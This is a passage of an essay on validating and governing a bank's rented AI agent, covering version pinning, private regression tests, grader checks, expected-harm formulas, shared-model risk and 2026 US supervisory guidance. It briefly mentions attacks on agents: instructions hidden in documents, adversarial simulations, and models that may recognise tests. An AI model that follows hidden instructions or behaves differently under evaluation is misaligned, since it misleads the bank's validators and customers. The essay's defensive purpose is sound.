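Holdout validation requires test data that played no part in fitting the model. The bank knows this about the loans it held back from its scorecard, but it cannot know it about a public benchmark, because the developer may have collected the questions and answers with its training data. Many public questions are also so easy that they don't distinguish current models. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) tested three OpenAI models on 30 questions from MMLU-Pro, a widely used knowledge test. Only two of the questions had a success rate between 10 and 90 percent on any of the models.

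The scorecard always returns the same number for the same applicant, whereas a language model normally picks each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, and at zero the model should always pick the most probable token. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) explains why outputs vary even then. Computers round off as they add, so the order of additions slightly affects the total, and that order can depend on the hardware, the software and the other requests a server is handling. The difference is sometimes enough to change a token. Some customers can no longer choose the temperature. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page, the October 2026 version of its API (the interface through which customers' software sends requests) rejects any request that specifies one.

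The bank also cannot respond to drift by refitting the model, and the developer might not offer fine-tuning. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, on 6 January 2027 remaining customers will lose the ability to start new jobs on its self-serve fine-tuning service. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will stop working when OpenAI retires their base models. When the agent meets a retraining trigger, the bank would instead revise the agent's instructions, documents or tool permissions, or change models.

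The developer can also withdraw the champion. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. On 30 September 2026, it announced the retirement of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it shut the model down two months later. OpenAI promises six months' notice for most models and three for specialised variants, but may give only about two weeks for previews and can act faster for safety or compliance reasons. Microsoft sets retirement dates 18 months after launch, with a similar exception for emergencies, according to its *model retirements* page.

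*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) warns that a vendor's upgrade can change a firm's results without setting off any of the firm's alerts. A bank that runs downloaded weights on its own servers avoids most of this risk because it can keep the same version for as long as it likes.

### How much rented models change

A 2023 study by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou did much to raise concern about changing models. It compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites its best-known result, that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52 to 10 percent. Much of the fall came from formatting marks that the June version put around its code. The study is now mainly of historical interest, because OpenAI shut down the March version in March 2026 and scheduled the June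 version's shutdown for that October.

Xu and Wu provide better evidence about current models. They tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 900 questions covering specialist knowledge, olympiad mathematics and instruction following, asking each question 50 times. They counted a change in a question's success rate as reliable if it was at least 20 percentage points and statistically significant. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, average scores rose in all three subjects, but success rates fell reliably on 5 to 8.3 percent of the questions.

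Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the instruction-following score fell by 3.9 points under strict marking, but only 0.04 points when the marking software ignored small differences in format. The bank's software has to read the agent's tool requests, so a change in format could stop a repayment schedule from updating even if the plan was sensible. The overall rates may not apply to the bank, because Xu and Wu deliberately chose benchmarks that the models neither always passed nor always failed.

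Those were announced upgrades, and the customer chose when to switch. Evidence of unannounced changes is patchier. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a 2026 study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. But the developer can point that name at a newer version, so the result does not show that a fixed version changed.

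In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 rented models every hour for more than four months. They sent each model a very short prompt and recorded the probabilities it assigned to possible first tokens of its reply. If the average probabilities moved by more than their usual fluctuation, the model or the equipment running it had changed. They found 37 suspected changes that nobody had disclosed.

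All but three of the changes affected open-weight models, which anyone can host, so the study is weak evidence that the largest developers change their own models without notice. The method costs about 14 cents a year per model at GPT-4.1 prices, but it works only if the provider returns token probabilities. It also cannot show whether customers would notice a change.

A model's behaviour can change even when its weights do not. Chishti and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of faults in August 2025, including errors that sent up to 16 percent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers.

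### Private tasks and paired comparisons

The bank can start by pinning the model, which means requesting a dated version instead of a name that the developer may reassign to another version. Ordinary upgrades then don't reach customers until the pinned version's retirement date.

Next, the bank needs a substitute for the held-back loans. Staff can write several hundred tasks based on past hardship cases, with personal details changed. Each task has a customer message, a test account and a standard for an acceptable result, for example that the plan follows the policy and the confirmation letter matches the new schedule. The bank keeps the tasks private, and its contract should bar the developer from training on them. The bank reruns the tasks whenever the model, instructions, documents or tools change, and at regular intervals in case something changed without notice.

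Chishti and colleagues would group such tasks by type of risk and set a separate pass mark for each group. A bank might accept a few clumsy letters but no unauthorised write-offs. If a new version misses any mark, the bank does not adopt it until someone has reviewed the failures. Chishti and colleagues tried the approach on only 25 programming prompts and admit that they chose their thresholds by intuition. This kind of gate also cannot stop a change the developer has already made.

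Suppose the bank runs an old and a new version on the same 500 tasks.

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 430 | 30 |
| Old version fails | 14 | 26 |

The versions disagree on 44 tasks, and the old one does better on 30 of them. As in its paired bias tests, the bank can apply McNemar's test, which gives

(|30 − 14| − 1)² / (30 + 14) = 225 / 44 ≈ 5.1

This again exceeds the cut-off of 3.84. Subtracting 1 makes the test slightly stricter, and *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) applies this correction when there are at least 25 disagreements. Without the correction, the result would be 5.8.

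The pass rate fell from 92 to 88.8 percent. If the bank had treated the results as two unrelated samples of 500 instead of pairing them, the equivalent statistic would have been about 3.0, and the bank would have put the decline down to chance. Kübler and colleagues show that only the disagreements help to establish which version is better, so a bank can save money by dropping tasks on which the versions are unlikely to differ. It would still need those tasks to estimate how often the agent succeeds overall. Staff should also read all 44 disagreements, because one wrongly changed schedule may matter more than several improved letters.

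### Repeated runs

One run per task is enough to compare two versions overall, but it is unreliable for judging any particular task. When Xu and Wu picked one run at random for each question, 175 answers went from right to wrong across their nine comparisons. Only 87 of these were reliable declines when judged on the full set of 50 runs. The single runs also missed more than half of the 202 reliable declines found in the full set.

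*Beyond the Mean* (2026) uses a method from clinical psychology for telling whether a patient has really improved or merely scored differently on the day. It asks each version of the model the same question several times and uses the answers to estimate the standard error of the change in success rate. It treats the change as reliable if it exceeds 1.96 times that standard error.

Repeated runs also show how dependable the agent is. If it succeeds 90 percent of the time and the runs are independent, the chance of eight successes in a row is

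0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

Repeated runs of an agent on the same task may not be independent. An agent that always fails the same tenth of its tasks has the same 90 percent average as one that fails at random in a tenth of its runs, but it passes 90 percent of the tasks in every one of eight runs. Staff could find out what the failed tasks have in common and handle those cases themselves, which they could not do if the failures were random. The bank should therefore record the share of tasks the agent passes every time as well as the average.

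Some failures are serious enough that the bank wants to see none. If the agent gets through n independent cases without one, its true failure rate could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

at 95 percent confidence. Ahmadi Achachlouei works out that 12 clean cases still allow a failure rate of about 22 percent, and that bringing the limit down to 1 percent takes 299. Variants of one case do not count as independent, so the bank cannot reach 299 by rewording a dozen cases.

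### Checking the graders

Running 500 tasks eight times on each of two versions produces 8,000 results, so the bank will probably need a model grader, a language model that marks another model's answers. The bank has to measure the grader's mistakes before relying on it.

*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how Verint, a customer-service software company, compared automatic graders with human markers when it had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a question-answering system that handles 5.3 million chats a month. Three people marked a sample of answers without seeing the automatic marks. On Verint's own questions, the best grader accepted 90.5 percent of the correct answers and 37.5 percent of the wrong ones. A correctness measure from RAGAS, a widely used toolkit, barely distinguished between them, accepting 76 percent of the correct answers and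 69 percent of the wrong ones.

A simple formula corrects for such errors. If a grader accepts a share s of correct answers and a share f of wrong ones, and passes a share q overall, the true share of correct answers is

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Going by the figures for Verint's best grader, 80 percent of answers are correct when it passes 80 percent of them, but only 61 percent are correct when it passes 70 percent. A 10-point fall in the pass rate would therefore reflect a fall of about 19 points in the share of correct answers.

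The correction depends on accurate estimates of s and f. People marked only 55 answers to Verint's own questions, so the grader's true rate of accepting wrong answers could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 58 percent. Casey and colleagues used a Bayesian analysis to carry this uncertainty into their comparison of models. But they applied the same error rates to every model, which would make the comparison misleading if the grader accepted wrong answers more often from some models than from others.

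The grader is usually a rented model too. Verint's grader ran on Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic retired from its own platforms in June 2026. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment that used a dated version of GPT-4o as an evaluator. The effect appeared in all eight runs in May 2026 and in none of the eight in June. The researchers inferred a silent update, though they had no direct evidence of one. A bank can check for such changes by keeping a set of answers marked by people and testing the grader on it before each comparison.

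### Parallel running and migration

Before switching versions, the bank can send copies of real requests to both the old and new versions, but let only the old one act on them. This is easy with scorecards, because calculating a second score affects nobody. A new agent, however, would have to work on a copy of the account system, or customers might end up with two repayment schedules. The comparison also gets weaker after the first reply, since the customer responds only to the old version. Testers can simulate the rest of the conversation, although how well such tests predict behaviour in use is a separate question.

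Changing the underlying model means validating the whole agent again. *AI Assurance* (2026) points out that a single question may pass through several model calls, for example to check its safety, classify it, rewrite it as a search query, answer it and format the answer. Each call has its own prompt, and each prompt may work differently on the new model.

The effort needed to adapt prompts to a new model varies between firms. Ueno, Kogo and colleagues (2025), in *GenAIOps for GenAI Model-Agility*, expect that rewriting prompts for a new model can take as much effort as writing them for a new application. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the software firm Tursio took a couple of months to complete its first migration. Tursio later cut this to a couple of weeks by running a fixed set of tests, rewriting only the prompts that failed and repeating until everything passed. Verint found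 that its old prompt worked surprisingly well on other models. An automatic prompt optimiser from Amazon lowered the new model's correctness by about 3 points on one public test set.

*When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) studied a much larger sample of code changes in which open-source applications moved away from retired OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. An estimated 82 percent of the migrations came after the shutdown date. The figure was 89 percent for Anthropic's models, which had 60 to 114 days' notice, and about 13 percent for OpenAI's Assistants API, which had a year's notice. Longer notice probably helps, but developers may also have had to plan ahead because replacing the Assistants API meant rewriting code instead of changing a model's name.

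Not every late migration involved a broken product. Reviewers classed 40 percent of the genuine late migrations as repairs to live systems, and some of the rest may have involved applications that nobody was using. Some failures were hard to spot, as with one dog-breed identification application that hid the error and answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

The typical migration added 6 lines of code to an application that only used prompts, 63 to one with agents or tools, and 693 to one with a fine-tuned model. Banks presumably prepare better than most open-source projects, and testing and approval would probably take them more effort than the code, but the comparison still suggests that fine-tuned agents take the most work to move. Only 4.5 percent of the change descriptions mentioned an evaluation or a regression test, so many developers may have changed models without measuring the effect.

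### When champion–challenger testing survives

Verint's migration was effectively a champion–challenger test. The champion was the existing system, and each challenger was the same system with a different model and, where necessary, a revised prompt. Casey and colleagues rejected candidates that could not produce the required format, answered too slowly or did not clearly improve on the old system's correctness. Claude 4.5 Haiku would have won on correctness alone, with a gain of about 13 points on Verint's own questions. Verint instead chose Qwen3-32B, which gained about 10 points but cost less and was available in every region, and used Amazon's Nova 2 Lite where customers needed file processing.

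The bank can do the same if it treats the model, instructions, documents and tools as one system. It must run both versions on the same tasks, score the results by a method it trusts, and control when the switch happens. To learn why one version did better, it should change one part at a time. If the provider updates the model without notice, the bank cannot run the comparison because the old champion is already gone. The bank can partly protect itself by saving several of the agent's answers to every private task while the version is still available. It can still use those records after the version is retired, but it cannot try the old version on new tasks.

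Retirement also prevents a bank from keeping its champion when a challenger does worse, as it would with a scorecard. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) explored a compromise, which is to adopt the new model but send risky cases back to the old one. It showed that this can work on small open-weight models, although no single warning sign identified the risky cases across all tasks and updates. The method requires access to the models' internal probabilities, and the old model must still be running. If a bank's rented champion is about to be retired and every challenger does worse on some kinds of case, the bank will have to give those cases to its staff.

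## The view that the lifecycle still works if controls are added

The bank has found substitutes for many of the controls it lost. It now compares decisions on paired applications instead of screening features, and tests the agent on private tasks instead of held-back loans. Each substitute fits a stage already in the bank's procedures. On this view, the lifecycle is sound and only its list of controls is out of date. The same view underlies NIST's work and the main international standard on AI management. The OCC, by contrast, reserved its April 2026 model risk guidance for models like the scorecard and aimed its November 2026 framework mainly at generative and agentic models.

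The view is strongest on four duties that do not depend on how the model was trained. The bank needs an inventory, because it cannot govern an agent it does not know about. It also needs independent challenge. SR 11-7 asked for reviewers with the competence to find flaws, an incentive to look for them and enough influence to get them fixed. A reviewer of the loan-servicing agent may test it with difficult customer messages instead of examining weights, but still needs all three. The bank has to monitor the agent because customers, policies and models change. Finally, someone at the bank has to answer for a wrong repayment schedule, even if another firm's model produced it.

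There is also a practical argument for keeping both systems in a single inventory. The agent can use the scorecard as a tool, and a single inventory can show that dependency. If two departments govern the systems under different rules, each may assume the other has checked how the agent uses the score.

### What NIST and ISO added

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) keeps the actions recommended in the agency's 2023 framework, which NIST regards as already applicable to generative models, and adds more under the same headings. One suggested addition is to record the underlying foundation model, its version and the means of access in each inventory entry. An inventory of scorecards had little need for these details. The entry for the loan-servicing agent would give the dated version the bank has pinned and note that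 the bank reaches it through the developer's API. When the developer announces that it will retire that version, staff can search the inventory for every system that will stop working.

NIST also suggests re-evaluating any third-party model after it has been fine-tuned, monitoring third-party systems continuously, and testing fallbacks, which may include processing cases by hand. These suggestions fit the problems of a rented model fairly well. But they are voluntary, and in many of them NIST asks an organisation to "establish policies and procedures" without specifying what the policies should require. NIST wrote them for generative AI in general. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (Prakash, Lind and Sisodia, 2026) points out that an organisation following the profile still has to design its own agent registry, permission enforcement and procedure for withdrawing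 an agent's access.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, audits and corrections through which an organisation manages its AI. ISO describes the standard as process-oriented and compatible with its standards for quality and information security, so a bank certified under those can extend its existing arrangements. NIST has published a crosswalk that matches clauses of the standard to parts of its own framework.

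The standard's control on suppliers, A.10.3, is the most relevant to a rented model. In Aviso Consultancy's wording, it requires an organisation to establish a process to ensure that its use of suppliers' services, products or materials fits its approach to responsible AI. The bank might meet this requirement by having procurement staff check, before the bank signs a contract, how much notice the developer gives before retiring a model and whether the developer may train on the bank's test tasks.

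A bank can follow a process of this kind properly and still learn little. If the developer declines to describe its training data, the bank can record the refusal, accept the risk and satisfy the control. Davies, in *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, considers the standard light on detail and not prescriptive. That makes it easy to apply to a new kind of system, but it also means a certificate shows little about what the bank found out.

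### What carries over from model risk management

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) assess which parts of bank model risk management still work for agents. Both work in the Federal Reserve System, one of the authorities that issued SR 11-7, but they write in a personal capacity and call their work preliminary. The table gives their main judgments.

| Banking practice | Equivalent for agents | Does it transfer? | Main difficulty |
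|---|---|---|---|
| Model inventory | Register of agents, ranked by autonomy, reversibility and reach | Yes | The rank has to determine the safeguards |
| Three lines of defence | Separate teams to build, review and audit agents | Yes | None given |
| Conceptual soundness review | Review of the agent's architecture and limits | Yes | None given |
| Effective challenge | Independent red-teaming, in which testers attack the system | Partly | Attackers adapt |
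| Ongoing monitoring | Records of behaviour and of base-model versions | Partly | Conditions shift, and models may recognise tests |
| Probability of default | Probability of a harmful action | Partly | Few past cases, and the rate changes |
| Expected-loss formula | Expected-harm formula | In structure | The factors rise together |
| Output is an estimate | Output is an action | No | Consequences matter more than error |
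| Diversification | Spreading risk over many agents | No, if they share a model | Agents fail together |
| Capital | Limits, human review and the ability to reverse actions | No | Harms have no common unit |

The "yes" for conceptual soundness needs qualifying. Nagaraj and Lee replace the old review with a review of how the bank has built and restricted the agent. The bank can carry out the new review, but the review leaves open questions about the underlying model that only the developer can answer.

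Effective challenge and ongoing monitoring transfer only partly, but Nagaraj and Lee propose useful changes to both. They would validate again when the base model has a new version, and they want red teams to look for broad, low-effort attacks as well as spectacular ones. In their simulation, a moderate attack on several weaknesses at once broke every limit they had set.

The analogy fails outright for capital. A bank holds capital to absorb unexpected loan losses, which works because both are sums of money. But there is no agreed way to weigh leaked hardship letters against wrongly charged fees, and a reserve cannot undo an irreversible action. Nagaraj and Lee would therefore replace the capital calculation with a search for the cheapest set of safeguards that keeps each kind of harm within its own limit.

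### Estimating expected harm

Banks estimate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the probability of default, the share of the money they would lose and the amount outstanding. Nagaraj and Lee adapt this to agents:

expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × reach

If each step has a probability h of being harmful, the probability that a single step is harmless is 1 − h. If the steps are independent, the probability that all T of them are harmless is (1 − h)^T, so the probability of at least one harmful action is

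P = 1 − (1 − h)^T

Suppose h is 0.001, so that the agent avoids harm in 99.9 percent of its steps. Over 500 steps,

P = 1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 0.39

or about 39 percent. If a hardship case takes eight steps, the bank would reach 500 after about sixty customers.

| Steps (T) | Chance of at least one harmful action, with h = 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8% |
| 50 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 500 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 63% |

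Nagaraj and Lee define T as the number of steps between human checkpoints. If a person reviews the agent's work every 50 steps, the chance of a harmful action before the next review is about 5 percent. A run of 500 steps still has ten such intervals, so the reviews help only if the reviewer notices mistakes in time to correct them.

The calculation also depends on whether errors are independent. If most errors come from one out-of-date policy document, the agent may make none for weeks and then dozens in a day. For the same average h, this clustering lowers the chance of any harm in a given batch but makes the bad batches much worse.

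Severity is the size of the harm that remains after the bank has caught and repaired what it can:

severity = magnitude × (1 − ψ), where ψ = chance of detection in time × chance of repair once detected

Suppose a wrong schedule costs a customer $400 in fees, and the bank catches 80 percent of these errors in time and can correct 90 percent of those it catches. Then ψ is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72, and severity is $400 × (1 − 0.72), or $112. If a faulty action could affect 30 accounts, the expected harm over 500 steps is 0.39 × $112 × 30, or about $1,300. The bank could lower that figure without knowing how the model was trained, either by improving detection or by restricting the agent to one account at a time.

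Multiplying averages is risky, however, because an attack can worsen all three factors at once. Nagaraj and Lee simulated 500,000 customer sessions of 12 steps each. In an attacked session, the chance that any given step was financially harmful rose from 0.004 to 0.18, recoverability fell from 0.85 to 0.25, and reach grew two and a half times. By the formula above, the chance of at least one such step in a session rises from about 5 percent to about 91 percent.

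Averaging each factor separately and multiplying the results gave an average loss of $838 per session, but the actual average was $1,775. Only 3 percent of sessions were under attack, yet they accounted for 98 percent of the worst 1 percent of sessions.

The dollar figures are illustrative. Nagaraj and Lee chose plausible parameters that would make the pattern visible, did not calibrate them to any real deployment, and describe calibration as the main unsolved problem. The problem is serious for the bank because, by the rule for clean test cases that Ahmadi Achachlouei applies, it would need about 3,000 independent steps without a harmful one just to show, at 95 percent confidence, that h is below 0.001. Even that result would apply to test conditions, and an attacker aims to create different ones. The formula is useful for deciding where a safeguard would help most, but a validator should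 not accept an agent on the basis of a small number obtained by multiplying three guesses.

### Agents that share a base model

Nagaraj and Lee's main concern is a risk that the bank could not detect even if it estimated all these quantities correctly. A hundred banks might each have an agent with a 1 percent chance of a serious failure in a given month. If the failures are independent, one agent fails in an average month, and the chance that ten or more fail in the same month is less than one in ten million. If every agent instead runs on the same model and all the failures come from faults in that model, the average is still one failure a month, but all hundred agents fail in one month out of a hundred and none fail in the other 99.

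A validator at any one of these banks sees the same 1 percent in both cases. Even if every bank had a complete inventory, an excellent red team and a named person in charge, the group would still be exposed to a bad update or an attack that works on the shared model.

Nagaraj and Lee's simulation shows a less extreme version. They calculated the buffer each agent would need to cover recoverable financial losses at the 99th percentile. A single agent needed $2,245. In a fleet of 256 independent agents, each needed only $153, because good results offset bad ones. When the 256 agents shared a base model, each needed $782. Like the earlier numbers, these are illustrative, and the size of the gap depends on how strongly the simulated failures are correlated.

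Real banks would differ in their instructions, tools and permissions, so a fault in the shared model might cause damage at one bank and none at another. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that such differences help if they stop an attack from transferring. They also warn that agents can start to fail together, even if they use different models, when bad conditions lead them to rely more heavily on one another's outputs.

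NIST's profile calls this risk "algorithmic monocultures" and suggests that organisations consider it when ranking their systems by risk. A single bank can do little with that suggestion because it doesn't know which models its competitors use. But a supervisor could count how many banks rely on the same model if every bank's inventory recorded the underlying model, as NIST proposes. This added control inside each firm would then inform a decision made above the level of individual firms. Nagaraj and Lee want such a decision to limit shared dependence before anything goes wrong, so their monograph supports keeping model risk management as a foundation but not relying on it alone.

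### Redrawing the stages

Other researchers have kept the idea of a lifecycle and redrawn its stages for language models. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) describes the most detailed recent version, with 32 stages in four layers.

| Layer | Number of stages | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 6 | Sourcing, annotation, synthetic data, provenance |
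| Model | 9 | Pretraining, fine-tuning, alignment, signing, red-teaming |
| Distribution | 5 | Registry, dependencies, updates |
| Application | 12 | Retrieval, monitoring, agent permissions, decommissioning |

Batzolis and colleagues start a new stage wherever there is a material change in who could attack the system, what they could reach or how they would get access. For example, they separate supervised fine-tuning, where someone who prepares example answers could plant harmful ones, from alignment, where someone who ranks answers could corrupt the rankings. If both were part of a single stage called "model building", a reviewer might check one group of workers and overlook the other.

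They also identify three handoffs. The data team gives its records to the model team, which gives documentation to those who distribute the model, and the provider passes much of the responsibility to the deployer. The loan-servicing bank is at the end of this chain. The 15 stages in the first two layers take place mostly at the model developer, so redrawing them shows the bank more precisely what it cannot inspect.

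Batzolis and colleagues then sorted provisions from NIST's framework, the EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001 into their layers. They labelled each provision by whether it shapes decisions, such as which data to use, or produces evidence, such as logs and incident reports. In the first two layers, 10 of 11 provisions shaped decisions. From the boundary between the model and distribution layers onwards, all 22 produced evidence. They conclude that firms make the most consequential choices early, where regulators see least, and generate most of the evidence later. A firm could meet every later requirement even if no outsider had checked its early decisions.

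That is a plausible account of the bank's position, but the numbers are less firm than they look. Batzolis and colleagues derived the model from existing literature and have not validated it. They describe the mapping as interpretive and accept that other analysts might place some provisions elsewhere. They also apply their labels somewhat inconsistently. They say the EU's duties for general-purpose models produce evidence, and they place two of those duties in the early layers, but they count only one evidence-producing provision in those layers. The clean split between 10 of 11 and 22 of 22 may partly reflect how they defined the two labels.

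The framework is also a burden to use, because an organisation would have to consider 32 stages, 12 operational functions and 9 governance categories, or 53 units in all. Batzolis and colleagues suggest starting with the four layers and three handoffs, and adding the rest as the organisation gains experience.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, September 2026) sets out a simpler scheme for agents, with six phases: specification, design, training, evaluation, deployment and monitoring. Each phase has a list of evidence and a decision on whether to continue, with stricter requirements where failure would do more harm. The phases would be familiar to someone who learned CRISP-DM in 2000. Syed and colleagues say that nobody has yet validated the scheme empirically. So for now the case for redrawn lifecycles rests on how well they organise known problems, and there is no evidence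 that firms using them have fewer failures.

### Medical devices as a test

Medical devices offer a better test of whether a lifecycle can be adapted to changing models, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a device off the market. The FDA's "total product lifecycle" approach covers a device from design to its performance in use. Manufacturers normally have to return to the agency before making a significant change, which works less well for software that its maker wants to retrain every few months than for a device such as a pacemaker.

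Congress dealt with the problem in December 2022 by giving the FDA explicit authority to approve predetermined change control plans. In such a plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The agency issued final guidance on plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

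For software that flags suspected strokes on brain scans, the plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on images from new scanners, provided that it still detects a stated share of strokes in a separate set of cases. This resembles champion–challenger testing, with a regulator approving the test criteria beforehand. The FDA removed a conflict between safety review and retraining by adding a control to its existing lifecycle.

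The plan is harder to apply to a generative device for two reasons. First, the manufacturer has to describe future changes, but if it rents the underlying model, the model's developer decides what the next version will be like. The manufacturer could pin a version and set tests that any successor must pass, much as the bank does, but it might have to withdraw a feature if no successor passed before the developer retired the old version. A manufacturer running downloaded weights would have far less trouble. Second, changes under a plan are supposed to keep the device within its intended use. The limits of that use are clear for software that marks a scan, but much less clear for a system that will discuss any symptom a patient mentions.

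The FDA has approached generative devices through the same lifecycle. In November 2024 it asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee how the total product lifecycle approach should apply to them, and in November 2025 it consulted the committee about generative devices for mental health. Committee advice is much weaker evidence than a record of devices that have changed safely under approved change plans. These plans support the added-controls view where the manufacturer controls the model and can define the task, but those conditions tend not to hold when the manufacturer rents a general-purpose model.

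Hospitals also use agents for administrative and clinical work, and Prakash and colleagues propose a five-layer lifecycle for managing them. The layers cover a registry, coordination between agents, limits on patient data, enforcement of rules while agents run, and retirement. In their simulations, the lifecycle reduced incidents by 56 to 63 percent compared with no governance. However, they assumed the probabilities of incidents and detection, and their simplified version of NIST's framework did not explicitly represent several of the functions on which their own scheme did best, so the comparison was almost bound to favor their scheme. The more informative result is that about 80 percent of the benefit disappeared when the simulated hospitals stalled in adopting the scheme, since half-completed registries are common.

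### Whether the stages ever described practice

Some problems with lifecycle models predate foundation models. In *AI Lifecycle Models Need To Be Revised*, Haakman, Cruz and colleagues (2020) interviewed 17 people at ING, a large European bank, about their machine-learning projects and compared the answers with CRISP-DM and two lifecycle models from Microsoft. At least some of these models omitted or underemphasized data collection, feasibility studies, documentation, monitoring and model risk assessment. Model risk assessment was compulsory at ING but appeared in none of the three models.

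The interviewees did not always settle requirements beforehand either. Requirements for data and models often became clear only once a team had an initial model. Some projects began with a new technique or dataset, and the team then looked for a use for it. An objector can therefore argue that the lifecycle never accurately described even predictive projects, and that adding controls to it does not fix this.

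Trabelsi, Benzarti and colleagues (2026), in *From Business Problems to AI Solutions*, found a related gap in the planning stage when they reviewed 18 approaches, including CRISP-DM and the revision by Haakman and colleagues. Most of the approaches listed a specified machine-learning task or algorithm among their outputs. Only four gave partial guidance on how to derive one from a business problem such as reducing customer churn, and none gave systematic guidance.

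The ING study is limited as evidence about today's systems because it covers one bank, relies on what people said about their own work, and predates the general use of language models. ING could not use opaque models for most purposes at the time, since it required models that staff could interpret and explain. Still, Haakman and colleagues kept the lifecycle approach. They added the missing stages and recommended that other industries adapt the lifecycle models to their own circumstances.

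The best reply to the objection is that a checklist can be useful without describing the work. A surgical team's checklist makes sure that someone has confirmed the patient's identity, but it doesn't explain how to operate or set the order of the operation. Similarly, the bank can require a purpose statement, a test report and a named owner before launch, even if the team wrote the purpose statement last. At ING, documentation let risk staff assess a model, helped others reproduce it and helped people who joined later understand it. But one interviewee complained that colleagues spent 70 percent of their time "writing Word documents to explain their code is compliant", so each item on the list has to be worth the time it takes.

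A checklist helps less with another problem at ING, which was speed. Haakman and colleagues found that continuous retraining clashed with risk review, because each new version needed fresh documents and a manual audit. Their remedy was to automate more of the checking. The loan-servicing agent would make the clash worse, since staff can change its behaviour by editing a policy document, and the bank can't hold a full review every time someone corrects a paragraph. The bank would have to decide in advance which edits need only an automatic run of the private tasks and which need a person's approval, as a device manufacturer does in a change plan.

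## The view that generative and agentic AI need separate rules from predictive models

The bank could govern the agent under rules written for that kind of system, instead of working out how each of the scorecard's procedures applies to it. US bank supervisors moved in this direction in 2026. On 17 April, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance on model risk management (SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve, Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC). The new guidance excludes agentic AI and generative AI, which produces content such as text and images. In November, the OCC issued a framework mainly for the systems the April guidance omits. Neither document sets requirements for banks, so the United States has separate guidance for these systems but no separate rules.

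### The argument for a separate framework

Michael Hsu, who led the OCC as Acting Comptroller from May 2021 to February 2025, wrote in an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) that banks govern models, software and purchased services under three different sets of procedures. A language model with tools belongs in all three categories, because it calculates outputs from inputs, carries out tasks and comes from a vendor. If a bank treats it only as a model, reviewers may overlook what it can do with its tools. Applying all three sets of procedures may still miss new kinds of risk, such as instructions that an attacker hides in a document for the model to read.

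Hsu calls this kind of mistake a category error and gives two earlier examples from banking. Before the 2008 financial crisis, investors and regulators treated all AAA-rated securities as similarly safe, although some were built from much riskier mortgage debt than others. Before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, banks and supervisors classified deposits in several ways, such as retail or wholesale, but when the market lost confidence in the bank, the distinction that mattered was between insured and uninsured deposits.

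The deposit example is also a reason to avoid fixed rules for generative AI, since that category could go out of date too. Hsu recognises this danger and does not recommend one approach for every bank. A bank might fit AI into its existing procedures, combine and modify them for each use, or build a new framework, but it should revisit the choice often. But he considers existing procedures unfit for some systems, such as an agent that researches and trades shares without further human involvement.

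Nagaraj and Lee expect the three lines of defence, which separate building, reviewing and auditing, to apply to agents as well. Hsu disagrees, and asks who the first and second lines would be when a bank uses an AI coding tool to rewrite old software. This is easier to answer for the loan-servicing agent, because the loan department can run it while the risk department reviews it. The three lines may therefore apply to some uses of AI and not others.

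Another argument for separate rules is that validation can take too long. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (2026), an opinion piece, warns that attackers will not wait for a bank to validate its defensive AI tools. A bank that waits for those tools to pass a process designed for loan-loss models may be less safe. But the April guidance already allows a bank with an urgent need to use a model before validation is complete, as long as it considers suitable safeguards, such as limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. The agencies could have offered the same flexibility for generative AI without excluding it from the guidance.

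### What the April guidance covers

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn input data into "quantitative estimates". The 2011 definition also required quantitative estimates, but Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that the word "complex" is new. The agencies now also exclude simple spreadsheet arithmetic and rule-based software that doesn't use such theory.

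The scorecard fits the definition reasonably well, since it uses a statistical method to estimate a probability. The agent is harder to classify. Its underlying model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and each probability is a quantitative estimate, but the bank uses the resulting letter or repayment schedule. The agencies avoided this argument by excluding generative and agentic AI by name in a footnote, which describes them as "novel and rapidly evolving".

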